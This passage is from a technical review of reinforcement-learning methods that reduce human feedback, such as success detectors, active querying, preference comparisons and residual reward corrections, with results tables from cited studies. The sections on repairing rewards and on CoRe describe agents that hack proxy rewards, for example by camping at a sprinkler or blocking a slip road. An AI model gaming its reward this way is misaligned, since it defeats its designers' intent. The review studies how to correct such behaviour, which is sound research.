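*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a method called VICE, which keeps retraining the detector as the agent learns, to separate the person's success examples from states the agent has recently visited. If the agent starts flying to the curtain, pictures of the curtain fill up the failure set and their scores fall, so the agent has to look for something else.

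This procedure also puts the agent's real successes into the failure set. They keep a higher score than the curtain because similar states appear among the person's examples. If the detector trains on equal numbers from both sets, its ideal output for a state is

a / (a + b)

where a is the state's share of the success examples and b is its share of the visited states. The curtain never appears among the examples, so its ideal output is 0. A view of the chair that is equally common in both sets gets 0.5. The full method also takes into account how likely the agent was to choose each recorded action. In theory, this lets the learned score settle at the logarithm of the probability of success.

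Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed detector, trained once on success examples and on states visited by a random policy. A third agent received the true reward, 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The tasks were moving through a small maze, making a four-legged "ant" crawl to a point 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, for the version of each method that aims for success at every step.

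| Task | Success examples | Fixed detector | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed detector, the ant hardly got closer to its goal. VICE did better than training on the true reward on two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to shaping, since the learned score can rise before the agent reaches the goal. The evidence for this is better on the pusher task than on the ant task, where results with the true reward varied widely between runs.

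VICE doesn't need a person to judge success during training, but it needs many success examples beforehand. A simulator can easily generate 10,000 of them, whereas a person would have to bring about each success before recording it.

### Asking about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues cut the number of examples by having a person label states during training. At fixed intervals, their program shows the person the highest-scoring state since the last label, and the person says whether it is a success.

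The more common rule in active learning, the study of which items to label, is to ask about the most uncertain item. If three recent states have scores of 0.97, 0.50 and 0.03, the common rule asks about the state scored 0.50, while Singh and colleagues' rule asks about the one scored 0.97. If the person labels that state a failure, the answer corrects a detector mistake that is already drawing the agent towards it. If the person labels it a success, the detector gains a success example, which is rarer and more useful than another failure. Singh and colleagues report that asking about uncertain states worked less well, but they give no figures.

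Their rule can't find the opposite mistake. If a real success scores 0.03, the program never shows it to the person, and the agent has little reason to return to it.

The experiments tested the method on a real robot arm that saw only camera images. The three tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into any of several empty slots on a shelf. Each task started with 80 success examples. One version combined the questions to the human with VICE, and others used only one of the two or a fixed detector. Success rates are over ten trials.

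| | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Environment steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Robot time | 90 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Success with VICE and questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Success with VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Success with a fixed detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Including the initial examples, the person supplied between 105 and 155 labels per task, and the questions covered less than half a percent of the steps. This is a small amount of feedback for learning from images. However, ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A policy that works 74 percent of the time would succeed in all ten trials about one time in twenty. The trials also don't show how much the results would change if the robot were trained again. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues trained each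 version five times, the combined method was the most reliable across the three tasks.

The person answering the questions gave real verdicts, but Singh and colleagues report no study with outside participants. Their comparison of the combined method with VICE alone also does not show how much the choice of questions mattered, because the combined method received 25 to 75 extra labels. A version with the same number of randomly chosen questions would have separated the effect of choosing the questions from the effect of having more labels.

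On the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also trained an agent rewarded only for how close the robot's gripper was to its intended final position. The gripper moved straight there, but the cloth didn't end up draped over the box.

### Failures that need no verdict

When success is rare, a program can label random attempts as failures and usually be right. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train a reward model before a person answers any questions. Their method, SDP, records 50,000 steps of random behaviour and labels every step with the lowest possible reward. The reward model and the agent both train on these labelled steps. The agent then practises briefly, so that the first questions the person answers are about behaviour unlike the random recordings.

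Most of these experiments used preference comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two clips. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods on nine simulated robot tasks and had a program answer the questions. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 method-task combinations and made no significant difference in the others.

A study with 16 people then tested SDP on two tasks. Seven people trained a pendulum to swing up and balance, with 40 comparisons per method, and 12 did a similar task with a pole on a cart, with 48. In both, SDP significantly outperformed the same learning method without the head start on at least one of the two measures. Both methods received the same number of comparisons, so the study shows better learning from a given amount of feedback, but not how many comparisons SDP would save at a given level of performance.

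Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate two sets of 48 comparisons would take at most about eight minutes. Waiting for the agent to train probably took up much of the remaining time, and a count of comparisons doesn't include that wait.

The same idea could supply a success detector with its first examples of failure. If 1 percent of random flights succeed, labelling 1,000 random flights as failures produces about ten wrong labels. At a success rate of 20 percent, about 200 labels would be wrong, all of them on the successes that the detector most needs to recognise. The method therefore suits tasks where success is so rare that most verdicts are predictable.

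Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had tested their methods with people other than the study's own authors.

### When to ask

A question is wasted if the agent would have learned just as well without the answer. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid such questions by tracking the agent's progress. Under their method, SPARQ, the agent asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It then has to wait before asking again.

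The SPARQ experiments used a simulated arm that has to grasp a cube. The arm received a reward of 1 for a grasp, plus a potential-based term for its distance from the cube. The answer to each question was a corrective action, which the arm carried out in place of its own.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of question budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
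| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |

SPARQ and random asking both used about half as many questions as constant asking. Muraleedharan and J H suggest that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They report that SPARQ spread its questions more evenly, which might be easier on a person, but they report no human participants. Because the simulator supplied the success reward on every attempt, the experiment measures a saving in corrections but not in judgments of success.

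Satici and Roberts (2025), in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, have the agent request a reward only when its confidence is low. Confidence depends on how clearly the agent favours one action over the others and, in the best version, on how precisely a reward model predicts the reward. When the agent makes no request, it learns from the predicted reward. An agent can be confident and wrong, so the program also multiplies its confidence by

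1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of steps since the last true reward. The agent requests a reward when the result is 0.25 or less.

The table compares this version with ordinary training, which uses the true reward at every step. Each figure is the number of true rewards the median run needed to learn the task.

| Task | Ordinary training | Requests only at low confidence | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
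| Collecting a key and opening a lock | 226,000 | 123,000 | 54% |
| Pushing a block with a robot arm | 961,000 | 216,000 | 22% |
| Parking a car | 431,000 | 101,000 | 23% |

The final scores were similar to those from ordinary training, but the multiplier may explain much of the saving. Even at the maximum confidence of 1, confidence times the multiplier falls to 0.25 after three steps without a reward, so the agent asks at least once every four steps. If training took equally long, a fixed schedule of one reward every four steps would need 25 percent of the rewards, close to the figures for pushing and parking. On the key task, Satici and Roberts tested a version that ignored confidence and used only the time since the last reward. It needed 180,000 rewards and scored somewhat lower, so confidence seems to help there. They report no such test for the other two tasks.

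The multiplier is still useful as a safeguard. Without it, the parking agent needed only about 27,000 rewards, but it scored much worse than with ordinary training.

A program supplied all of these rewards. At five seconds each, a person would need 300 hours to supply the 216,000 rewards for the pushing task. The method may be useful when computing the reward requires a computationally heavy simulation, but the experiment doesn't show that a person could supply enough rewards to train a robot this way.

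The choice of questions seems to matter more when the agent's mistakes reinforce one another. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train language models on reasoning problems, most of which come without correct answers. The program samples several answers to a problem and treats the most common one as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common, and performance eventually collapses. In an initial test, obtaining the correct answers to randomly chosen problems didn't prevent the collapse.

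Wang and colleagues instead look for problems where a wrong majority would distort training the most. Suppose five of eight sampled answers agree on a wrong result. If the other three are right, the majority vote rewards the wrong answers and penalises the right ones. If the other three are also wrong, scoring against the true answer would give all eight the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the wrong vote does twice as much damage in the first case. Their method, CARE, predicts this damage before requesting any true answers. It uses the majority answer where that seems reliable, requests the true answer where the predicted damage is greatest, and drops the remaining problems.

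With true answers to 20 percent of the problems, CARE consistently outperformed training on majority votes alone and came much closer to the results of training with all the answers. These answers came from existing datasets, not from people judging attempts during training.

Asking better questions can also help. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identifies which features a person's earlier teaching left unclear and asks for comparisons that concern them. It also explains what to pay attention to. In simulation, targeting the questions improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 percent when questions were few. In a study with people, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended reward, and they worked better together.

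A success detector can learn from comparisons as well as yes-or-no answers. *Beyond Labels* trains classifiers by asking people to rank several items or pick one out, and chooses the questions that should provide the most information per second. On a word-sentiment task, this reduced learning time by more than 57 percent compared with active learning from single labels. For the drone, a person might pick the best of several landing photographs, though someone would still have to say whether the best one is good enough.

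### What has to be true for a detector to work

All of these savings depend on the detector's input containing the information that the person uses to judge success. Singh and colleagues' detector took a single 84-by-84-pixel image, which is enough to show a book in a slot but wouldn't show whether the robot had bent the book's cover on the way. If a person beside the robot notices the bent cover and answers "failure", the detector receives opposite labels for images that look the same. Showing the person only the detector's image makes the labels more consistent, but it also hides the damage, and an agent could learn to produce scenes that merely look right.

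The verdicts also need to be consistent for other reasons. If one person accepts a crooked mug and another rejects it, the detector can't satisfy both. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how reliable each person is while the agent trains. After each episode, their program asks several trainers whether the agent's most uncertain actions were right or wrong. In the formula they build on, a trainer who is right with probability C and has approved an action Δ more times than they have rejected it multiplies the odds in its favour by

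(C / (1 − C))^Δ

Two approvals from a trainer who is right 80 percent of the time multiply the odds that an action is correct by 16. Two from a trainer who is right 55 percent of the time multiply them by only about 1.5, and an approval from someone who is usually wrong counts against the action. The agents learned faster in most of the tasks when the questions were about uncertain actions, but the trainers were simulated. Real people may share a misconception, and their agreement would then make them look reliable.

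Finally, the detector has to give sensible scores to states unlike those in its training data. VICE makes this harder for unusual successes. If every example shows the book in the left slot, a book in the right slot counts only as a visited state, and its score falls just as the curtain's did. Singh and colleagues avoided this by including examples of both positions. If a designer can't list every kind of success in advance, some questions should be about randomly chosen low-scoring states. This takes many questions when success is rare. In the earlier table, only 5 of the 9,410 episodes marked "failure" were real successes, so a person would have to check nearly 1,900 of them, on average, to find one.

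## Correcting an automatic reward with comparisons or running feedback

If a drone keeps crashing, labeling every flight a failure doesn't show which flights were least bad. A person can often tell, and could compare two flights or react during a flight whenever the drone does something sensible. Both kinds of feedback also suit goals with no clear line between success and failure, such as flying smoothly.

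With comparisons, someone still has to judge success at some point, and running feedback requires a person to watch while the agent acts.

### From choices to rewards

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a formula that connects a person's choices to rewards. Most methods use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the current reward function gives to two clips, the probability that the person prefers A is

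P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the two clips have equal total rewards, the predicted probability that the person chooses clip A is 50 percent. If A's total is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. The program trains the reward function to minimise −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the clip the person chose. If the person chooses a clip that had a probability of 73 percent, the loss is 0.31. If they choose the other clip, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the rewards in the chosen clip and lowers those in the rejected one.

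The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change it as long as the clips have the same length. But the added reward can give the agent a reason to delay, as the hovering bonus did.

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) shows this problem in an experiment where an agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid as quickly as possible. A program compared clips of the agent's behaviour by their average distance from the goal. The experiment tested PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns the entire reward from comparisons. After 40 comparisons, PEBBLE's reward function correctly gave lower rewards to squares further from the goal, but all the rewards were positive. PEBBLE needed 96 comparisons to learn a suitable reward, while Verma and Metcalf's own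 method, PRIOR, needed 40. PRIOR estimates which states matter most for predicting the agent's later states and the answers to the comparisons, and encourages the reward function to reflect those estimates.

Much of that saving may come from getting the sign of the rewards right. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best policy, although PRIOR's rewards were closer to the true ones. A designer who knows that delay is bad can make the rewards negative without collecting human feedback.

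### A fixed reward and a learned correction

The same idea applies to anything else a program can already compute. Instead of learning the whole reward from comparisons, the designer can start with a proxy reward and learn only a correction term:

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a)

Here r⁰ is the proxy and r′ is the correction. Their sum resembles the sum of known terms and verdicts that Reddy and colleagues used, except that r′ is a learned function, so it also provides a reward for steps that nobody has judged. Unlike a potential-based term, r′ can change which policy is best, and the designer wants this when the proxy is wrong.

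Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, train the correction like this:

1. The designer supplies r⁰, which they call the prior. It can be a hand-written formula, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations.
2. A program rescales the prior if necessary, so that it isn't much larger than the correction.
3. A neural network receives the state, the action and the value of the prior. Its output is the correction, which a final function (tanh) keeps between −1 and 1.
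4. At intervals, the teacher compares pairs of clips, each 50 steps long.
5. The program trains the correction by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss for the sum r⁰ + r′. The prior stays fixed.
6. The program recalculates the rewards of all stored steps, and the agent continues training on them until the next round of comparisons.

Suppose the prior is the negative of the drone's distance from the pad. In clip A, the drone stays close to the pad but faces the door, and its 50 rewards add up to −10. In clip B, it is a little further away but faces the chair, and its rewards add up to −15. With the prior alone, the predicted probability that the person prefers B is only 0.7 percent. If they choose B, the correction has to make up the 5-point difference. A correction only 0.2 higher per step in B than in A adds 10 to B's total relative to A's over 50 steps, and the predicted probability rises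 to 99.3 percent.

Cao and colleagues derive their method from an objective that penalises the square of the correction, which would keep the combined reward close to the prior. In practice, they replace this penalty with the limit of ±1, which doesn't discourage corrections smaller than that. A correction of 0.9 therefore incurs no penalty, even in a state where the prior was already right.

Keeping the prior fixed seems to matter. Cao and colleagues trained a reward network on demonstrations for a button-pressing task, then continued training the same network on comparisons. Success stalled at 20 percent, and the training signal reaching the network fell almost to zero when they switched to comparisons. When they instead used the demonstration-based reward as a fixed prior and added a separate correction, success rose to 100 percent.

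### How many comparisons the prior saves

Cao and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot arms and walking robots, with ten training runs per task. A program chose between clips by comparing their true rewards. All three kinds of prior generally gave better results than PEBBLE with the same number of comparisons.

Neither the prior nor the correction was enough by itself. On two robot-arm tasks, agents that trained only on the prior reached at most 60 percent success. Adding the correction raised this to 100 percent, even when the prior measured only the distance between the robot's hand and the object. Agents with the correction also reached 100 percent when the prior was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Comparisons can therefore provide the step-by-step guidance that a success reward lacks, although in this test a program checked for success at every step.

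On the two tasks where the agent saw only camera images, the hand-written and language-generated priors alone almost never led to success. They could use the object's starting position but not its current one. The correction had to supply most of the information about the goal, and agents trained with the correction learned both tasks.

The clearest evidence of a saving in feedback comes from tests with fewer comparisons. The standard schedule on the robot-arm tasks was 50 comparisons every 5,000 environment steps, or 5,000 comparisons over 500,000 steps. Cao and colleagues reduced either the number of comparisons per round or the frequency of rounds. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 percent both with five comparisons per round (500 in total) and with 50 comparisons every 20,000 steps (1,250 in total). With the hand-written and language-generated priors, success stayed at 85 percent or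 more under every reduced schedule, so these priors achieved more with 500 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 1,250. The prior learned from demonstrations did less well when rounds were small, because it gave poor guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

At about four seconds per comparison, as in Christiano and colleagues' study, 500 comparisons would take a person 33 minutes and 5,000 would take more than five and a half hours. These times are only estimates, because here the program made the comparisons.

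A prior can also introduce errors that the correction has to undo. For a walking robot, the language model GPT-5 wrote a reward that added points for speed to points for good posture, so a robot that stood still at the right height could earn half of the maximum. The true reward multiplied speed by posture, so a robot needed both to score highly. The correction first had to cancel the reward for standing still, and the agent learned more slowly than with a simple prior for staying upright.

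### Wrong answers and real people

Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of mistake on the button-pressing task. In the first, the program chose between clips at random, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it made most of its mistakes when the clips were similar. In the second, it reversed a fixed share of its answers, including obvious ones. The table gives final success rates.

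| | Mistakes mostly on close pairs | 10% of answers reversed | 15% of answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without a prior | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Language-generated prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the first uses PEBBLE as its baseline and trains for 300,000 steps, while the other two use a different comparison method and train for 500,000. Within each column, all three priors helped, but they didn't fully protect the agent from reversed answers. With the hand-written prior, success fell by more than half when the share of reversed answers rose from 10 to 15 percent.

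In a small study, five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window. Each training run used 400 comparisons, and the prior measured only the distance from the robot's hand to the object. The agent learned faster and succeeded more often with this prior than with PEBBLE.

The screen also showed the total true reward of each clip. Cao and colleagues intended this as a guide for difficult pairs, and they report that in such pairs most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy. But this number would not be available in a real task where only people can judge success, so the study is weaker evidence for such tasks than one in which people saw only the clips.

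### How a limited correction can undo a reversed prior

Cao and colleagues also multiplied the hand-written prior for button-pressing by −1, so that it rewarded the robot for moving away from the button. An agent trained on this reward alone didn't learn the task. With the correction, success reached 100 percent, which is surprising because the correction can't exceed ±1.

The size of the prior partly explains this. The correction can differ by up to 2 between two states, so it can reverse any smaller difference in the prior. Suppose the robot's hand is 0.1 metres from the button in one state and 0.3 metres in another. The reversed prior gives rewards of 0.1 and 0.3. Corrections of −0.2 and −0.6 turn these into −0.1 and −0.3, the rewards the original prior would have given.

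This depends on how the program rescales the prior, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Two states could then easily differ by 4, which is more than the correction can reverse. In the appendix, the program divides by the standard deviation only if it is above 1, which leaves these small distances unchanged. The appendix version fits the result better.

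The other reason is that the correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn one rule, that lower values are better, and apply it everywhere. Once the network has learned this rule, a reversed distance is as informative as a correct one. After 50,000 steps, or about 500 comparisons, the combined reward agreed with the true preferences almost every time.

The reversed prior still slowed learning on a task that involved unlocking a door. The agent eventually learned the task but took longer than with PEBBLE, so learning with a bad prior can be slower than learning without one.

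### Repairing a reward that the agent exploits

A prior that is wrong everywhere in the same way may be easier to correct than one that is badly wrong in a single place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies proxy rewards of the second kind. In one of its tasks, an agent moves around a grid and should water all the tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't. An agent trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

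Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), like Residual Reward Models, adds a learned correction to the proxy. The two methods differ in which attempts they select for people to judge and in how they change the reward after each judgment.

PBRR needs a reference policy, which can be any existing way of doing the task, even a poor one. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and the teacher compares its attempts with the reference policy's. In the tomato task, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. That is enough to beat an agent standing at the sprinkler, so the comparisons show that the sprinkler's reward is too high.

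The program then has to decide how to change the rewards. Suppose the proxy gives a total of 10 for hovering above a pad and 7 for landing, and the person prefers the landing. The correction could raise the score for landing or lower the score for hovering, and either would fit the answer. PBRR favours lowering the score of the rejected attempt. Its loss has three parts:

- The Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward.
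- A penalty on the squared correction for both attempts, if the original proxy agreed with the person's choice.
- A penalty on the squared correction for the preferred attempt only, if the proxy disagreed.

In the hovering example, the third part penalizes raising the score for landing but not lowering the score for hovering. The two penalties weaken as the program collects more pairs on which the proxy was right, so the correction can still raise rewards that were too low.

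Without these penalties, the agent may learn to copy the reference policy. In the tomato task, training with the Bradley-Terry loss alone raised the rewards for the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered. The agent went to those tomatoes and didn't explore the rest of the grid.

### Four tasks with flawed proxies

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulated environments. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons in each round.

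| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What the agent does | Reference policy | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real government policies | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
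| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks a slip road so that other cars can't join | Imitates a few runs of a simulated driver | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Rewards standing at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than the alternatives on every task except traffic control, where a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons did equally well. Two rounds of the traffic task use only 722 comparisons, which left little room for the proxy to reduce the number further.

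The first results came from three training runs per method, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more. With all nine runs, PBRR significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round on the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. No alternative significantly outperformed it on any task once the comparisons had begun.

A program gave all the answers by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward. PBRR assumes this same formula, which real people's answers may not follow. Performance fell on the tomato task when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the answers noisier, so that a pair that would have been answered correctly 90 percent of the time was answered correctly only 75 percent of the time.

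Residual Reward Models did poorly in these environments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined why in the tomato task. Their version of the method compared the current agent's attempts with one another, and all of these attempts headed for the sprinkler. The program ranked attempts higher if they passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the rewards around those few tomatoes and further encouraged the agent to take the same route. No attempt visited the other tomatoes, so the comparisons contained no information about them. In the robot-arm tasks, by contrast, following the prior at least brought the hand close to the object.

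Both differences between the methods seem to matter. PBRR became less stable with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Giving Residual Reward Models the three-part loss didn't make them as efficient as PBRR, except in traffic control.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well, apparently because it visited different situations from the agent. PBRR still needs a proxy reward that contains some useful information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a random neural network in the tomato task, PBRR no longer came close to the best performance.

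A repaired reward can also fail under longer training. In the insulin task, performance got worse when a new agent trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the agents had trained during the repair. The new agent probably found behaviour that none of the comparisons had covered.

### What the theory says about the saving

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which a proxy saves many comparisons. An agent chooses one of 100 options. The proxy ranks a bad option first and the best option second. The reference policy always picks a third option, which is better than the bad one. A single comparison between the agent's choice and the reference policy's choice lowers the score of the bad option, and the agent then picks the best. If the program compared random pairs instead, each pair would have a 2 in 100 chance of including the bad option, so it would take 50 comparisons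 on average to reach one that did.

The paper also describes how PBRR can stop too early. Suppose the second-ranked option is better than the reference policy's choice but isn't the best available. The person prefers it to the reference choice, and the proxy ranks the two the same way, so PBRR leaves the proxy unchanged and the agent never learns that a better option exists.

PBRR can avoid this by sometimes comparing other policies. Among the policies that could still be the best given the answers so far, it finds the two whose comparison would be most informative. If comparing these two would be much more informative than comparing the agent with the reference policy, PBRR compares them instead.

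For this version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, the return lost during training. They assume that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The limit grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the limit on the average loss per round halves when T quadruples.

PBRR's limit is the same as that of an earlier method that doesn't use a proxy, except for a slightly larger constant factor, and it doesn't depend on how good the proxy is. The limit shows that PBRR's way of choosing comparisons needn't do much harm in the worst case, but it doesn't prove that a proxy saves comparisons.

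It also does not apply to the version in the experiments, which always compared the agent with the reference policy. For that version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes perfectly reliable answers based on how far each attempt falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the reference policy is random, the result guarantees very little.

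### Using the same comparisons twice

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses comparisons to improve both the proxy and the correction. A language model writes several versions of a reward function in code, and CoRe keeps the version that agrees with the most comparisons, without training a separate agent to test each one. The same comparisons then train a correction that takes camera images as input, and the agent receives the sum of the two rewards.

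Choosing reward code by its agreement with comparisons can prevent some reward hacking. In a task where a robot had to hammer in a nail, choosing code only by task success could favour rewards that led the robot to strike the nail with the hammer's handle. Comparisons can penalise this even when the nail goes in.

The table gives success rates for three of the tasks and the average for all seven rigid-object tasks, over three training runs.

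| Reward | Pressing a button | Hammering | Inserting a peg | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59.3% | 54.0% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| Correction only | 8.7% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 59.0% |
| Both | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that interprets images and text, made all the comparisons, with no human involved. In a test of its accuracy, it preferred the clip with more progress 51.5 percent of the time, preferred the other clip 15.0 percent of the time, and expressed no preference for the rest. When it did choose, it was wrong about 23 percent of the time. This is higher than the 15 percent error rate that caused serious problems for Cao and colleagues, but their program also reversed obvious answers, whereas Gemini's mistakes may mostly involve similar clips.

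CoRe used 500 comparisons for each rigid-object task, while a similar method that also relied on a model's judgements used 5,000. The difference in effort was less than tenfold, because each of CoRe's comparisons covered eight images instead of two, and the model also estimated how important each image was. CoRe used 4,000 images per task, compared with 10,000 for the other method. Averaged over all ten tasks, using the models cost $0.37 per training run instead of $0.79. People doing the same work would also have had to look at more images for each answer, so they would probably have saved less than tenfold in time too.

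### When the person reacts throughout the attempt

The roles can also be reversed, with the environment supplying a sparse reward that defines the task and a person providing frequent guidance. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes the environment's reward as flawless but poor in information, and human feedback as rich in information but flawed. A trainer can tell immediately that an action was a good idea, but may be inattentive or have low standards.

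They started from TAMER, a system that learns from people who press buttons for "good" and "bad" as they watch it act. It trains a model, Ĥ(s, a), to predict the trainer's reaction to each action in each state, and takes the action with the best predicted reaction. TAMER learned quickly, but agents trained on the environment's reward often eventually outperformed it.

Knox and Stone tested eight ways to combine human feedback with the task's reward on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, so it doesn't indicate which actions help. Nineteen people first trained models with their feedback. Knox and Stone chose the best model and one with typical performance, then let the agent practise for 500 episodes with no further human feedback.

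The table compares the total reward over those episodes with that of an agent without human feedback. It covers runs in which Q-values started low.

| How the agent uses the predicted reaction | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Receives it as an extra input | Worse |
| Uses it to set the starting Q-values | Not consistently better |
| Always adds it to the Q-values | Better |
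| Gets the trainer's favourite action as an extra option | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
| Adds it to the Q-values only when choosing actions, with a fading weight | Best |
| Takes the trainer's favourite action with a fading probability | Second best |
| Turns it into a potential for each state | Little effect |

In the best method, the predicted reaction affects which action the agent picks but not what it learns about the action's value. Suppose a drone's Q-values are 0.48 for "right" and 0.40 for "hover", and the predicted reactions are −0.5 and +0.5. Adding the reactions with a weight of 0.2 gives scores of 0.38 and 0.50, so the drone hovers. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after every episode. After 100 episodes, the weight would be about 0.027 and the scores would be 0.47 and 0.41, so the drone would move right, as its own Q-values favor.

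The potential probably had little effect because the trainers reacted mainly to actions, not states. Knox and Stone set the potential of a state to the best predicted reaction among its actions. If a trainer always approves of turning towards the chair and disapproves of turning away, the best reaction is the same in every state, so the potential is constant and the shaping reward gives no guidance. The method keeps the best policy unchanged but discards most of the trainer's feedback.

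High starting Q-values, which usually encourage exploration, made most of the combinations less effective. The agent tried the trainer's preferred actions first, so their values dropped first, and the agent then turned to actions the trainer disliked.

These results cover one task, two human models and one learning algorithm. For each method with an adjustable setting, Knox and Stone reported results for the best of four to six values, and a designer would need extra training runs to find that value.

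### Feedback that only guides exploration

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues developed the idea of influencing actions directly, which they called policy shaping. They treat the person's approvals as evidence about which action is best, using the formula that Erskine and colleagues later built on. Suppose the agent's experience gives "right" a 40 percent chance of being the better of two actions, and a trainer who is right 80 percent of the time approves of it. The approval multiplies the odds by 4, raising the chance to 73 percent. If the agent's experience had given "right" only a 1 percent chance, the same approval would raise it to 4 percent. The person's influence therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, without a fixed schedule.

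Comparisons have a similarly limited role in Human-Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method Torne and colleagues published in 2023. A person looks at two states and picks the one that seems closer to the goal. A model learns from these answers which states are promising, and the agent returns to those states to explore further. The policy learns from the agent's own attempts rather than from a reward based on the answers. It treats the state each attempt reached as if it had been the goal, so every attempt becomes an example of how to reach some state.

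Wrong answers can therefore waste exploration, but they don't teach the policy to pursue the wrong goal. The method suits tasks whose goal is a particular state, such as a drone on a pad with its camera facing the chair. It is harder to apply when the person cares about the whole flight and not only where it ends.

### Comparing the human effort

GUIDE, a system from 2024, collects feedback from a person continuously while the agent acts and adds it to the environment's sparse reward. It also trains a model to imitate the person's feedback, so training can continue after they leave. In a study with 50 participants, ten minutes of feedback increased success rates by up to 30 percent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

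The table sets this beside the comparison methods, with an assumed four seconds per comparison.

| Study | Feedback | Time for a person | Who or what gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Metcalf | 40 comparisons | 3 minutes | A program |
| Cao and colleagues, smallest schedule | 500 comparisons | 33 minutes | A program |
| Cao and colleagues, study with people | 400 comparisons per run | 27 minutes | Five volunteers |
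| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round | 24 minutes to 7 hours per round | A program |
| Ni and colleagues | 150 to 500 comparisons | 10 to 33 minutes | An image-and-text model |
| GUIDE | Continuous reactions | 10 minutes | 50 participants |

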